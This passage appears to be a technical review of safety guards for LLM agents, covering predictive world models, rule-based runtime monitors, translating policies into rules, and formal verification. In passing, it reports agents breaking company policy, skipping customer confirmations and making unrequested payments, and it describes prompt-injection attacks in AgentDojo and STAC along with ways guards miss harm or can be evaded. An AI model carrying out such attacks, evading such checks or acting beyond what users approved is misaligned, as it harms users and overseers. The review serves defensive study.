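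Lin and colleagues also ran SafePred on SafetyDrift. It flagged 37.0% of the harmful runs and 44.4% of the harmless ones, which is worse than guessing. SafePred was designed for agents that work through a screen, and a competitor's test may understate its performance, but its near-perfect scores don't carry over to every setting.

### No prediction, advice or a veto

Most evaluations of predictive guards compare a complete system with no guard, which leaves open whether the predictions caused the improvement. In November 2026, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, separated the steps. They compared three conditions:

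- With no prediction, the agent acts on its own reasoning, subject to the environment's normal permissions.
- With advisory predictions, the agent may ask a world model about an action and is free to ignore the answer.
- With binding predictions, a guard checks each eligible action and blocks it if the predicted risk is too high. The agent then has to revise the action, and the guard checks the new version.

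The same language model normally served as both agent and world model. The digital tasks came from HarnessAudit, a benchmark of office-style workflows with limits on tools, data and information flow. Its safety score, from 0 to 100, falls when an agent crosses those limits, and its completion score gives partial credit.

| Model | Safety: none | Safety: advisory | Safety: binding | Completion: none | Completion: advisory | Completion: binding |
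|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 83.63 | 84.42 | 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 88.07 | 88.21 | 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 85.69 | 84.22 | 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 89.81 | 83.31 | 85.15 |

Binding predictions raised the safety score of all four models on these tasks, so the results in this table are better than the paper's title suggests. GPT-5.6-Terra gained 5.78 points of safety and lost 4.66 points of completion, GLM-5.3-Flash gained about 10 and lost more than 8, and Gemini-3.7-Flash gained less than 3 and lost no completion. Advice lowered the safety score of two models and slightly raised that of the other two.

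The results were worse in IS-Bench, where the agent does simulated household jobs. With binding predictions, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini-3.7-Flash but fell for the other three models, most sharply for GLM-5.3-Flash, from 28.3% to 21.2%. Binding predictions also used 6.3 times as many tokens as no prediction on the digital tasks, averaged across models, and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks. Each check requires a model call, and each block leads to another proposal and check.

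The world model's advice had so little effect partly because agents often didn't ask for it. They consulted the model in 25% to 47% of runs on the digital tasks, and GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted it on the household tasks. After a consultation on the digital tasks, agents changed their next action about nine times out of ten, but the new action wasn't necessarily safer. The recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was between 0% and 20%.

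Better predictions alone might not solve this. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave agents an exact clone of their environment to try actions in, so the forecasts were accurate. Across four kinds of games, navigation and robot tasks, average success still fell for six of the nine models and rose slightly for two. Requiring the agents to simulate before acting made the results worse. Some agents got stuck in loops of planning and simulating. The study measured task success, not safety, but a guard that only offers advice also depends on the agent's ability to use that advice.

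### Why an accurate predictor can miss most of the harm

Most actions are safe, so a predictor can be right most of the time by calling nearly everything safe. If $p$ is now the share of risky actions, and the predictor flags a share $t$ of these (its recall) and a share $f$ of the safe ones, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,t + (1-p)(1-f)$$

Choosing the more accurate of two predictors can mean choosing the one that misses more risky actions. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 actions are risky. A predictor that flags 10 of them and no safe ones is 96% accurate but misses 40. A second predictor flags 45 of them along with 95 safe ones, so it misses only five but is 90% accurate.

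Zhao and colleagues tested seven models as predictors on recorded runs, and several had high accuracy but low recall. The models also often did poorly at naming at least one of the rules an action would break, particularly when they had only general safety guidance instead of the task's rules. A predictive guard therefore still depends on someone having written down what counts as harm.

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, found a similar imbalance in predictions of the state itself. They gave seven language models the complete state of a simulated system, a tool call and the tool's code, and asked them to predict the tool's reply and the changes to the state. The models predicted the resulting state correctly 99% to 100% of the time when the call changed nothing, but 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. Accuracy fell from between 36% and 72% for a single change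 to 4% or less for five changes. Many of the failed predictions reported no change, which is among the worst mistakes a guard's world model could make.

The predicted reply showed little sign of these errors. For four of the models, at least half of the wrong state predictions in calls with three or more changes came with a completely correct reply. An agent or approver that read only the reply would have had no reason to suspect those predictions.

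These figures probably understate how useful predictions could be to a guard. Liu and colleagues counted a predicted state as correct only if it matched exactly, so one wrong timestamp made it fail, even though a guard doesn't need the timestamp to detect that a call will delete a customer's account. They also turned off the models' extended reasoning in the main test. Accuracy depends heavily on the environment, and Li and colleagues report about 99% for single steps in some compact, structured text worlds.

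### Looking further ahead

The prediction horizon is how many steps ahead the model predicts. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, horizon 1 was the proposed action, horizon 2 the action after it, and so on up to 6 for digital tasks and 3 for household tasks. The model had to predict whether the action at that exact position would be risky. For several models, recall dropped noticeably after the first horizon while accuracy stayed fairly stable. The decline wasn't uniform, and in some cases recall recovered at longer horizons. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict how agents' environments change, had comparatively steady recall when it judged the distant step directly.

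Errors can build up when a model predicts each step from its prediction of the previous one. If each step had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, all six steps in a chain would be right only 74% of the time. Predicting a later result directly avoids the chain, but the model still has to predict both what the agent will do next and how the environment will respond. The test used the agent's recorded actions as the correct answer, so part of the decline may come from the difficulty of predicting the agent's choices. A guard faces the same difficulty if it has to stop the first of several steps that are harmful only in combination.

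*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. An agent that keeps revising its proposed action until the guard accepts it may end up with such an action, even if nobody intends it.

One of the recorded household runs shows how a revision can go wrong. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The guard blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't allow that strip to be switched off, so the agent proposed pouring again. The danger was the same, and the world model again predicted the hazard from the live strip, but its risk score fell to 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The guard allowed the action, and the run failed both the safety check and the task.

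### Did the predictions make the difference?

To test whether decisions depended on the content of the predictions, Zhao and colleagues altered the predictions in the binding condition. The most drastic version inverted them, so that the guard treated predicted safety as risk and vice versa. With Qwen3.5-27B, inversion raised the safety score on the digital tasks from 85.1 to 90.1 but lowered task completion from 82.4 to 13.7. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, inversion produced a perfect safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7.

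The likely explanation is that most actions are safe, so an inverted guard blocks most actions, and an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. A guard can therefore get a high safety score whether its predictions are good, useless or backwards, and the score can't show that it used them well. Evaluating a guard also requires the completion score.

The milder alterations are harder to interpret. Replacing the explanation with irrelevant text raised Qwen3.5-27B's safety score to 88.6 and lowered its completion score to 71.9. The researchers take such results as evidence that safety gains don't require valid predictions. But this alteration kept the original verdict of risky or safe, so the guard could still block actions based on a real prediction. The agent lost the reason for the block and the advice on what to do instead, which would explain why it finished less of its work. For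 Gemini-3.7-Flash, removing or damaging the explanation lowered both scores.

Xiong and colleagues have better evidence that the content of a forecast can matter. Their guard, Vanguard, first writes a summary of what it expects to happen and then judges whether the run is safe. On LPS-Bench, which tests long computer tasks, unsafe behaviour succeeded in 7.5% of cases with the forecast and in 16.3% when the researchers left it out. Supplying a summary of what actually happened next reduced the figure to 5.3%. A version trained without forecasting did worst, at 21.1%, which suggests that the benefit wasn't just a result of Vanguard having learned to rely on a forecast. On AgentDojo, leaving out the forecast also lowered the completion of harmless tasks, from 68.0% to 55.7%, so the forecast wasn't improving safety merely by stopping more work. The forecasts may have been more useful here than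 in the November study because they were trained specifically to help the safety judgement, while that study used general-purpose models as predictors.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced prediction with a trial run. In this sandbox-verified condition, the guard ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the current state and judged its observed effects. Violations still occurred later in the runs. Each verdict covered one action under the safety checks available in the sandbox, and the agent could fail to apply a warning to its later decisions. With Qwen3.5-27B, the safety score was 84.7 and completion was 78.3, both slightly lower than with normal predictions.

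For Gemini-3.7-Flash, however, the trial run raised the safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 and completion from 88.2 to 89.7, a gain that gets little attention in the paper's discussion. Prediction errors had apparently lowered this model's scores considerably. The trial run made little difference for GLM-5.3-Flash. Where a trial is possible, it seems the better choice for judging immediate effects, especially since Wu and colleagues found far fewer false blocks with observed effects than with predicted ones. For an email or a driver update that breaks something next month, a prediction may be the only available estimate of the outcome, and prediction errors are hardest to detect in these cases.

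## What does matching an action against written rules catch and miss?

A guard can check an email against written rules without predicting what will happen if it is sent. The check usually takes milliseconds, needs no language model when the agent acts, and gives the same answer each time it checks the same email. But somebody has to write the rules beforehand, and the guard will enforce them even where they are mistaken.

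### The parts of a rule

Wang and colleagues designed AgentSpec, a small language for writing such rules. Their rule for the $100 transfer to Bob is short:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here a transfer the agent is about to make. A change in the environment or the end of the task can also be a trigger. The condition follows `check`, and the exclamation mark means "not", so the rule applies if the recipient isn't a family member. The response follows `enforce`. Here the response is to ask the user, but it can also be to stop the agent, carry out a fixed action instead, or have the language model reconsider. If a rule has several conditions, all of them must be true to trigger the response.

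The difficult part of `is_to_family_member` is in a separate function, written in ordinary program code, that needs a correct list of the user's relatives. A rule for a household robot similarly depends on a list of objects that may get wet. It lets the robot pour water onto a houseplant, which is on the list, but not onto a laptop. That rule covered 96 of the 250 risky scenarios in the test.

With the full set of rules, the robot carried out none of the hazardous instructions, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the risk descriptions that came with the test, so the result shows that a few short rules can express many known hazards, not that people would have thought of those hazards in advance.

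### One call, the database and the history

In τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop under a written company policy. The airline allows at most five passengers per reservation. For a booking call with $n$ passengers, this means

$$\mathrm{book}(n) \rightarrow n \le 5$$

The arrow means that the condition on the right must hold whenever the call on the left occurs. The airline also lets customers change who is travelling, but not how many people. If $N_s(r)$ is the number of passengers that the database lists for reservation $r$ in the current state $s$, the rule is

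$$\mathrm{update}(r,n) \rightarrow n = N_s(r)$$

Neither formula refers to anything that happened earlier. For a rule such as "no deletion without earlier approval", Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, use temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. In that notation, the rule is

$$\square\,\forall x\,\big(\mathrm{delete}(x) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\mathrm{approved}(x)\big)$$

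The square means "at every point in the trace", $\forall x$ means "for every object $x$", and the black diamond means "at some earlier point". Together, they mean that the agent may delete an object only if someone approved that object's deletion earlier.

An approval under this formula never expires unless the diamond has a time limit. In one of Kekatos and colleagues' examples, consent to a data export is valid for 24 hours, so the export passes 12 hours after the consent and fails after 48. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) is stricter and lets each "yes" from a customer cover only one attempt. In one run, a booking failed because of a formatting error and the agent tried again without asking. The guard blocked the second attempt, and the agent gave up and transferred the customer to a person. The customer had agreed to that booking, so most people would probably call this a false block,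 but Yu and colleagues defend it because a retry can differ from what the customer approved.

Rules can also depend on the exact order of events. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a guard that lets a coding agent upload its work only after security scans have covered every recent edit. A scan that ran before the last edit doesn't count. FORGE also records which earlier messages and results could have influenced each action. This is useful when several agents work in parallel, because an approval given to one agent may be unrelated to what another is doing. Without FORGE, agents made 40 database queries without the required approval in 15 runs of a drug-safety system. With FORGE they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct.

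### Four rules for an airline desk

The airline's tools in τ²-bench carry out any well-formed call, even a cancellation that the policy forbids. Reddy and colleagues tested an agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated model. In 78% of the tasks it failed, the database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. In those cases, the agent had no reason to try again, and a manager reading the transcript would have had no reason to be suspicious.

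Reddy and colleagues added four rule checks, and the agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. When they repeated the test with 15 new runs per task, the gain was almost the same, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The improvement came mainly from the 26 tasks in which a rule blocked an action, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24 tasks, success rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

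The researchers then measured each rule's precision, the share of its blocks that were correct. They counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the blocked call. They checked the four rules and a fifth they had considered, about basic-economy tickets.

| Rule | Blocks | Correct blocks | Precision | Change in success without the rule (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
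| Cancel only eligible reservations | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 |
| Charge correctly for baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 |
| Restrict basic-economy tickets | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 |
| Keep the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 |

The cancellation rule was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. The baggage rule was wrong 40 times out of 42. Removing the passenger rule raised the success rate by four points, although all nine of its blocks were correct. That difference could be chance, but a correct block can also leave an agent stuck, so a rule's precision doesn't measure whether the customer gets served. In one task, the agent kept running into the same block without finding a permitted alternative, and it failed all five attempts.

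Reading the database clearly helped when a customer lied. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The cancellation rule checks the booking record, not the customer's account of it. Agents with the rule handled this task correctly in all 16 runs, compared with at most one in 16 for agents without it.

The overall gain is less certain outside this test because Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules from the policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks they had worked with. They also didn't test whether repeating the same rules in the agent's prompt would have helped as much. Each block came with a reason, so part of the improvement may come from the explanation rather than the block.

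Stronger models also broke the rules. With GPT-5.2, the same four checks raised success from 61.2% to 71.6%, though Reddy and colleagues ran that test only once. Palumbo and colleagues tested their own airline rules on three models, and average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, although Gemini 3.1 Pro fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%. The gain will presumably shrink as models learn to follow policies more consistently, since a check can only help when an agent is about to break a rule.

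### Tools that check for themselves

The shop's tools in τ²-bench already enforce many of its rules. If an agent tries to cancel an order that has shipped, the tool returns an error and changes nothing, so the agent can correct its mistake. A guard that checks the order's status first only repeats the tool's check.

Reddy and colleagues tested this on eight of the shop's tasks. The agent succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without extra rules and in 37 with them. The drop could be chance, but the researchers attribute most of it to a bug in one rule, which blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. On another benchmark, for function calls, their check blocked nothing in 200 tasks. They recommend leaving out duplicate rules or building the policy into the tool itself.

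The shop still needs a guard, because its policy also requires the agent to describe each change and get the customer's "yes" first. The tools can't check for the "yes" because it is in the conversation, not the order. Yu and colleagues found that 30.8% of the calls that changed the shop's data broke at least one of the policy clauses they measured, most often because the agent had skipped the confirmation. Their guard reduced this to 6.9%. The share of tasks completed hardly changed (52.4% without the guard and 50.2% with it), because the final database is the same with or without the customer's "yes".

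At the airline, where many violations make the final database wrong, the same guard reduced violations from 66.3% to 2.6% of data-changing calls. Task success rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, although that difference alone could be due to chance. The improvement was clearer when Yu and colleagues looked at how often an agent would succeed on the same task two, three or four times in a row.

The violation rates depend on how one reads the policy. If a single "yes" can cover several changes that the agent announced together, the rates without a guard fall to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the shop. The guard's advantage is then smaller but still substantial.

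### When nobody recorded the approval

Kekatos and colleagues tested five general rules on recorded runs, so no agent had to run again. Each rule required earlier approval for one type of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data outside, or changing a device or its settings. MonPoly, an existing program, can check recorded events against temporal formulas, which is called runtime verification.

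Many of the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants instructions in the emails, files or webpages that an agent reads. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o (1,354 of 1,931) and 29.3% of the harmless runs (36 of 123). On STAC, a collection of attacks split into several harmless-looking steps, they flagged 71.8%. STAC contains no harmless runs, so the false-alarm rate can't be measured there.

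A guard that interferes with nearly three in ten harmless runs would be hard to use. The main cause was the data. In AgentDojo, the user writes one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so the user never gets a chance to approve a particular step. None of the 6,899 recorded runs contains an approval. The part of the formula after the arrow is therefore always false, and the rule on deletions reduces to

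$$\square\,\forall x\,\neg\,\mathrm{delete}(x)$$

which forbids every deletion. The same happens to the rules on payments and emails. A simple list of risky words would have produced the same verdicts, as the researchers acknowledge. In the banking tasks, where paying people is the job, the rules flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks but also 79.2% of the harmless runs. In the travel tasks, which involve few payments, they flagged 16.5% and 11.1%.

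The five rules don't count a user's original request as approval, although a user who asks an agent to pay a bill has arguably already approved the payment. Counting the request as approval would require the guard to decide which actions it covers.

The recordings also contain the order of the calls but not their times, so the researchers couldn't try more selective rules with time limits on the same data and could only demonstrate them on logs they had written themselves. The missing times didn't directly cause the false alarms.

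Approvals aren't inherently hard to record. Of 1,980 runs from τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark, 52.5% contain explicit permission from the customer before the agent changed any data. But those runs have no labels for attacks, so they can't show how many the rules would catch.

A narrower rule, which used information the recordings do contain, gave better results. It flags a transfer only if the recipient has never appeared in the account's earlier transactions. On the banking tasks, it flagged 6 of 25 harmless runs, compared with 11 for the general rule on moving money, but it detected 70.0% of successful attacks, down from 79.2%. Across all the models in the data, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 harmless runs and added none. A rule based on past transactions also depends on a trustworthy record, since a false entry can change the verdict.

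An alarm has to come early enough to prevent harm. In 52.4% of the successful attacks, one of the five general rules would have fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it would have fired at that call, when a guard could still block it. But a replay can't show whether the agent would then have given up, finished the user's task or tried something else.

### From a policy document to working rules

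Companies usually write their policies for people. To turn a policy into rules, Palumbo and colleagues have a language model translate it into Datalog, a logic language developed for querying databases. A translated rule might deny any protected call that has no approval. They recommend checking the translation for coverage, meaning that each relevant requirement in the policy has at least one rule, and for faithfulness, meaning that each rule has a basis in the policy. Neither check guarantees a correct translation.

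Yu and colleagues restrict what the language model can write. A program first splits the policy into clauses. The model then proposes rules for each clause, but it must choose their conditions from a fixed list that a person prepared. The model does this five times, and only rules that appear in most of the attempts are kept. An ordinary program also checks each proposal against the tools' declared names and arguments. A simple program then enforces the finished rules without the language model.

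Of the 79 rules proposed for the airline, 29 could not have worked as written, and neither could 7 of the 53 proposed for the shop. After repairs and the removal of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules remained. In a separate experiment, the researchers left out all the checks, and 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work. The company Yu and colleagues work for hasn't released the software, but they have published every rule it enforced.

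Rules that run as written can still fail, and the remedy depends on the cause. The policy may have been translated into rules incorrectly, the policy itself may be incomplete, or a rule may refer to an action's name when the harm depends on the action's effect.

### Wrong translations

The shop required the agent to identify each customer first. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer, including the two tools that look customers up, so no conversation could have got past the first step. The automatic check found the deadlock and exempted those two tools.

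A reversed rule is harder to find. In a trial with a telephone company's policy, one clause required the agent to make sure a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The resulting rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they are appropriate. All its parts were valid, so it passed the automatic checks. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations, in which the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests from runs that had ended successfully.

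Some mistranslations are only slightly too broad. The airline doesn't allow changes to basic-economy flights, but it lets those passengers pay for a better cabin. The translated rule blocked both kinds of change because the same tool carries them out. The researchers examined 15 of its refusals of cabin-only changes, and at least four were clearly wrong. The separate rules they had written by hand to measure violations contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets couldn't reveal it.

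A translation can also leave out a clause. The language model proposed rules for only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline's policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the shop's. Of the 40 violations that remained at the shop, 21 concerned two requirements that had no rule, one on where a refund may go and the other on exchanging an item for an identical one. The handwritten set also lacked both requirements, which an audit discovered by comparing the set with another language model's judgements. After the researchers added them, the shop's measured violation rate with the guard rose from 3.3% to 6.9%. A low violation rate can therefore mean that the guard and the measurement omit the same requirements.

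Wang and colleagues saw similar errors when a language model wrote AgentSpec rules from examples. A rule to protect important configuration files covered only the files and folders in the examples. Another, meant to prevent damage from spilled liquids, banned all pouring, even onto houseplants.

### Gaps in the policy itself

Palumbo and colleagues point out that even a perfect translation of a policy into rules can't recover a condition that the policy omits. Comparing the rules with the policy text won't reveal the gap either, because the two agree.

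AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote one for each of its four settings. The banking policy allows payments to recipients whom the user has named or who already appear in the account's history. With this policy, none of 288 attacked runs reached the attacker's goal, compared with 46.5% without a guard. But in eight of the runs the agent made a payment that the user hadn't asked for to someone in the account's history, which the policy permits. The researchers suggest tying each payment to a specific request, but they haven't tested this.

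Progent, an earlier guard, also restricts tools and their arguments, but in its automatic version a language model writes the rules for each task from the user's request. This requires no company policy, and the rules can be as narrow as the task, but requests often omit details. When Yu and colleagues ran Progent on the same banking tasks, 5.6% of attacks succeeded, mostly where the request didn't identify the recipient's account. The agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks, falling from 79.2% to 62.5% with Progent and to 70.8% with the written-policy guard. Progent's developers report a better result across AgentDojo, with 1.0% of attacks succeeding and a loss of about three points on ordinary tasks. Yu and colleagues used a different agent model, were testing a competitor, and had revised their banking policy after seeing how it affected ordinary tasks.

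A policy can also be so strict that it blocks legitimate tasks. In the tasks based on Slack, a workplace chat service, the rules allowed the agent to contact people or open links only if the user had named them. This stopped every attack, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. If a user asks the agent to summarise an article that Bob posted, for example, the rule blocks the link because the user hasn't named it, just as it would block a link from an attacker. In the travel tasks, where users more often name the hotel or restaurant they want, completion fell only from 75% to 70%.

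Palumbo and colleagues' rules caused a smaller but still considerable drop in the completion of ordinary tasks across AgentDojo, from 83.7% to 62.5%, while reducing successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. A different policy, which forbade any consequential action after the agent had read untrusted material, stopped slightly more attacks but reduced completion to 33.2%. The same software enforced both policies, so the difference in completion comes from their rules.

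### A name without its effect

A rule can match a complete policy and still misjudge an action because the rule looks for a name. For example, AgentSpec's condition for destructive commands can look for `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, but it would miss `make clean`, whatever that command deletes. The text-based approvers that Wu and colleagues compared with CAPER had a similar weakness.

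Matching on names also causes false blocks. In Wang and colleagues' test of a coding agent, AgentSpec rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run after risky requests. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, including all 24 in the category for deserialisation, which turns stored data back into program objects. Deserialising data from a stranger can run hidden code, but these programs only loaded harmless data they had created themselves. The rule flagged them because it detected the operation without checking whether the data was safe.

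Rules can work better with more evidence about a tool. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tested rules for deciding which tools an agent may use at all. The test used eight harmless tools and eight malicious versions with the same descriptions and visible functions, so the descriptions could not be used to tell them apart. The rules worked best when they also used a log of system calls and the effects observed in a mock run. With that evidence, they classified 14 of the 16 tools correctly, apparently catching six of the malicious ones without blocking any harmless ones. Analysing the source code as well revealed more risky behaviour, but the rules then blocked more harmless tools, perhaps because many useful tools contain code that could do damage in other circumstances.

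Written rules can miss harm that lies in what a text says. Kekatos and colleagues also ran their five rules on R-Judge, a collection of agent records that people have labelled as safe or unsafe. The rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records, along with 16.3% of the safe ones. Many of the unsafe records involve bad advice, false information or a breach of privacy. An email with dangerous medical advice uses the same tool as an email with good advice and may go to the same approved recipient, so the guard would have to judge the advice itself to tell them apart.

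## What can be proved before an action runs?

Formal verification takes place earlier than a rule check, which runs when the agent is about to act. It proves mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input the specification allows. The program may be a tool that many agents will call or a plan that one agent has just written.

Suppose a bank's payment tool moves money with this code:

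```
transfer(from, to, n):
    a = balance[from]
    b = balance[to]
    balance[from] = a - n
    balance[to]   = b + n
```

The specification has two parts. The precondition describes what must hold before the call, here that the amount is positive and the paying account can cover it ($0 < n \le a$). The postcondition describes what must hold afterwards: no account is overdrawn, the recipient has exactly $n$ more than before, and the total across all accounts is unchanged. Verifiers write this as

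$$\{P\}\; C\; \{Q\}$$

which means that if the precondition $P$ holds and the code $C$ runs to its end, the postcondition $Q$ holds.

A simulated run might transfer $30 from an account with $100 to one with $20. It leaves $70 and $50, which is correct. A proof uses letters instead of figures. The paying account ends with $a-n$, which can't be negative because $n \le a$, and the total is unchanged because

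$$(a-n)+(b+n)=a+b$$

This argument covers every amount and every pair of balances, but it assumes two different accounts. If a customer transfers money from an account to itself, the last line of code overwrites the balance set by the line before it. The account ends with $a+n$, so the tool has created money. The proof fails on this case until the programmer changes the code or adds "the accounts differ" to the precondition.

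A tester who thought of that case could find the bug in one run, but trying every case is impossible. If the two balances and the amount are 32-bit numbers, there are about $8\times10^{28}$ combinations, and a computer testing a billion per second would need 2.5 trillion years.

A guard judges only one transfer at a time, but a proof is still useful when a trial run is impossible. The guard can check the precondition with a few comparisons and rely on the proof for the result. Neither a trial run nor a proof can show that the customer wanted to pay this recipient.

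### What a monitor can't enforce

Some requirements are out of reach for any guard that only watches an agent and stops it. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, showed that a monitor that follows a single run can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties. If a run violates a safety property, the violation shows at a definite point, and nothing that happens later can repair it. With $P$ now standing for the set of acceptable runs, this means

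$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \text{some finite beginning of } \sigma \text{ has no continuation in } P$$

"No refund above $500" and "no deletion without earlier approval" are safety properties. "Every customer who pays eventually gets a receipt" is a liveness property, which requires that something eventually happen. The monitor can never establish a violation of this requirement, because the receipt may still come no matter how long the customer has waited.

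Adding a deadline of 24 hours turns the receipt rule into a safety property, but a monitor that can only stop the agent still can't get the receipt sent, even if it detects that the deadline is about to pass. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) showed in *Edit Automata* that monitors can enforce more if they can also insert actions or hold them back. The Atomix software has some of this ability, since it delays a confirmation email until the whole trip settles.

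Secrecy raises a different problem. Suppose an agent reads an applicant's credit score and replies, "Your application is under review." Nobody can tell from this one run whether the reply depended on the score. One would have to know what the agent would have written if the score had been different. Clarkson and Schneider (2010), in *Hyperproperties*, gave a general account of requirements that concern sets of runs and not single runs. For a program that always responds to the same inputs in the same way, "the secret does not influence the output" becomes

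$$\forall \sigma_1,\sigma_2:\;\; \mathrm{public\ input}(\sigma_1)=\mathrm{public\ input}(\sigma_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{output}(\sigma_1)=\mathrm{output}(\sigma_2)$$

where the secrets in the two runs may differ.

A monitor can replace this rule with a stricter one, such as "send nothing outside after reading a secret", which is a safety property. Tether's data-flow rules work this way, but they block some actions that would leak nothing. A simulation guard could instead run the action twice with different secrets. In an ordinary program, different outputs would reveal a leak, but equal outputs would not rule out a leak with other secrets. With a language model, even a difference is hard to interpret, because the wording may change between two runs with the same secret.

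A proof can cover every pair of runs. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the program that controls the hardware and keeps applications apart). Proofcraft (2026) announced in August that it had completed the proof of confidentiality for seL4 on 64-bit ARM processors. The proof shows that an application running on the kernel can't learn information it isn't authorised to have, provided a published list of assumptions holds. Proofcraft had already proved that the kernel's code matches its specification and that applications can't alter each other's data without permission.

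### Why no verifier can settle every case

The difficulty in the `make clean` example is that no procedure can determine what every possible script does. The argument goes back to Turing's work of 1936. Suppose a checker could read any program and always answer correctly whether it will delete a file. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text, deletes a file if the answer is "no", and quits if the answer is "yes". The checker's answer about this program is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist. Rice (1953) extended the result to every question about what programs compute, except trivial ones whose answer is the same for all programs.

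The result rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but it is still possible to prove things about a particular program, and most useful programs are nothing like the one in the argument. Verifiers rely on compromises. Some accept only programs in a restricted language, perhaps one without loops, where the questions become answerable. Others approximate and reject whatever they can't show to be safe, which in a guard would mean false blocks. Many need a person to supply the key steps, such as a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop, which the software then checks.

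That help used to take a great deal of work. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) reports that the original proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, with about 11 spent on the proof itself and the rest on tools and libraries.

Language models can now supply much of this help. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs suits them well because a small, trustworthy program checks every step and rejects invalid ones. A model that invents a step wastes some computing time and can try again. This was a forecast at the time. *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) reported on Verina, a benchmark for writing verified code, where the best model produced successful proofs for 3.6% of the tasks with one attempt each.

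### No crashes in 123 libraries

By October 2026 the forecast had largely come true. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and record any crash. The researchers used the existing tests as specifications, so the proofs rule out crashes on every input within the bounds, not just the inputs tried.

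According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls into a library. They show that the compiled test program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. Each program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with fixed memory and a mathematical model of Linux in place of the real system. Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, a proof assistant whose small central program checked them.

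The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to the headline of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). No person could read that much, but nobody has to, as long as people read the specifications and trust the checker. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the project, reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. It also reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, which many programs use to read XML files. A buffer overflow is a write past the end of the memory set aside for some data, and attackers can often exploit it.

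The work took a few weeks. If all 15 people named on Anthropic's page had worked on it full time for six weeks, that would come to less than two person-years, compared with 20 for seL4. The reduction is large even if that estimate is several times too low. However, the seL4 proof established that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas the Anthropic proofs mostly establish that a program doesn't crash, so a library that always returned the wrong answer could pass. The estimate also leaves out the computing cost of Claude's attempts, and Claude could not prove some of the targets.

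Some of the proofs hold only for versions that Claude had patched. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) also cites Anthropic's remark that most users run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different C standard library (the basic functions that C programs rely on) from the one in the proofs. The common one, glibc, is much harder to verify. Its function for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps in the version Leip's team had to handle, compared with 14 instructions and 4 jumps in the simpler library on RISC-V.

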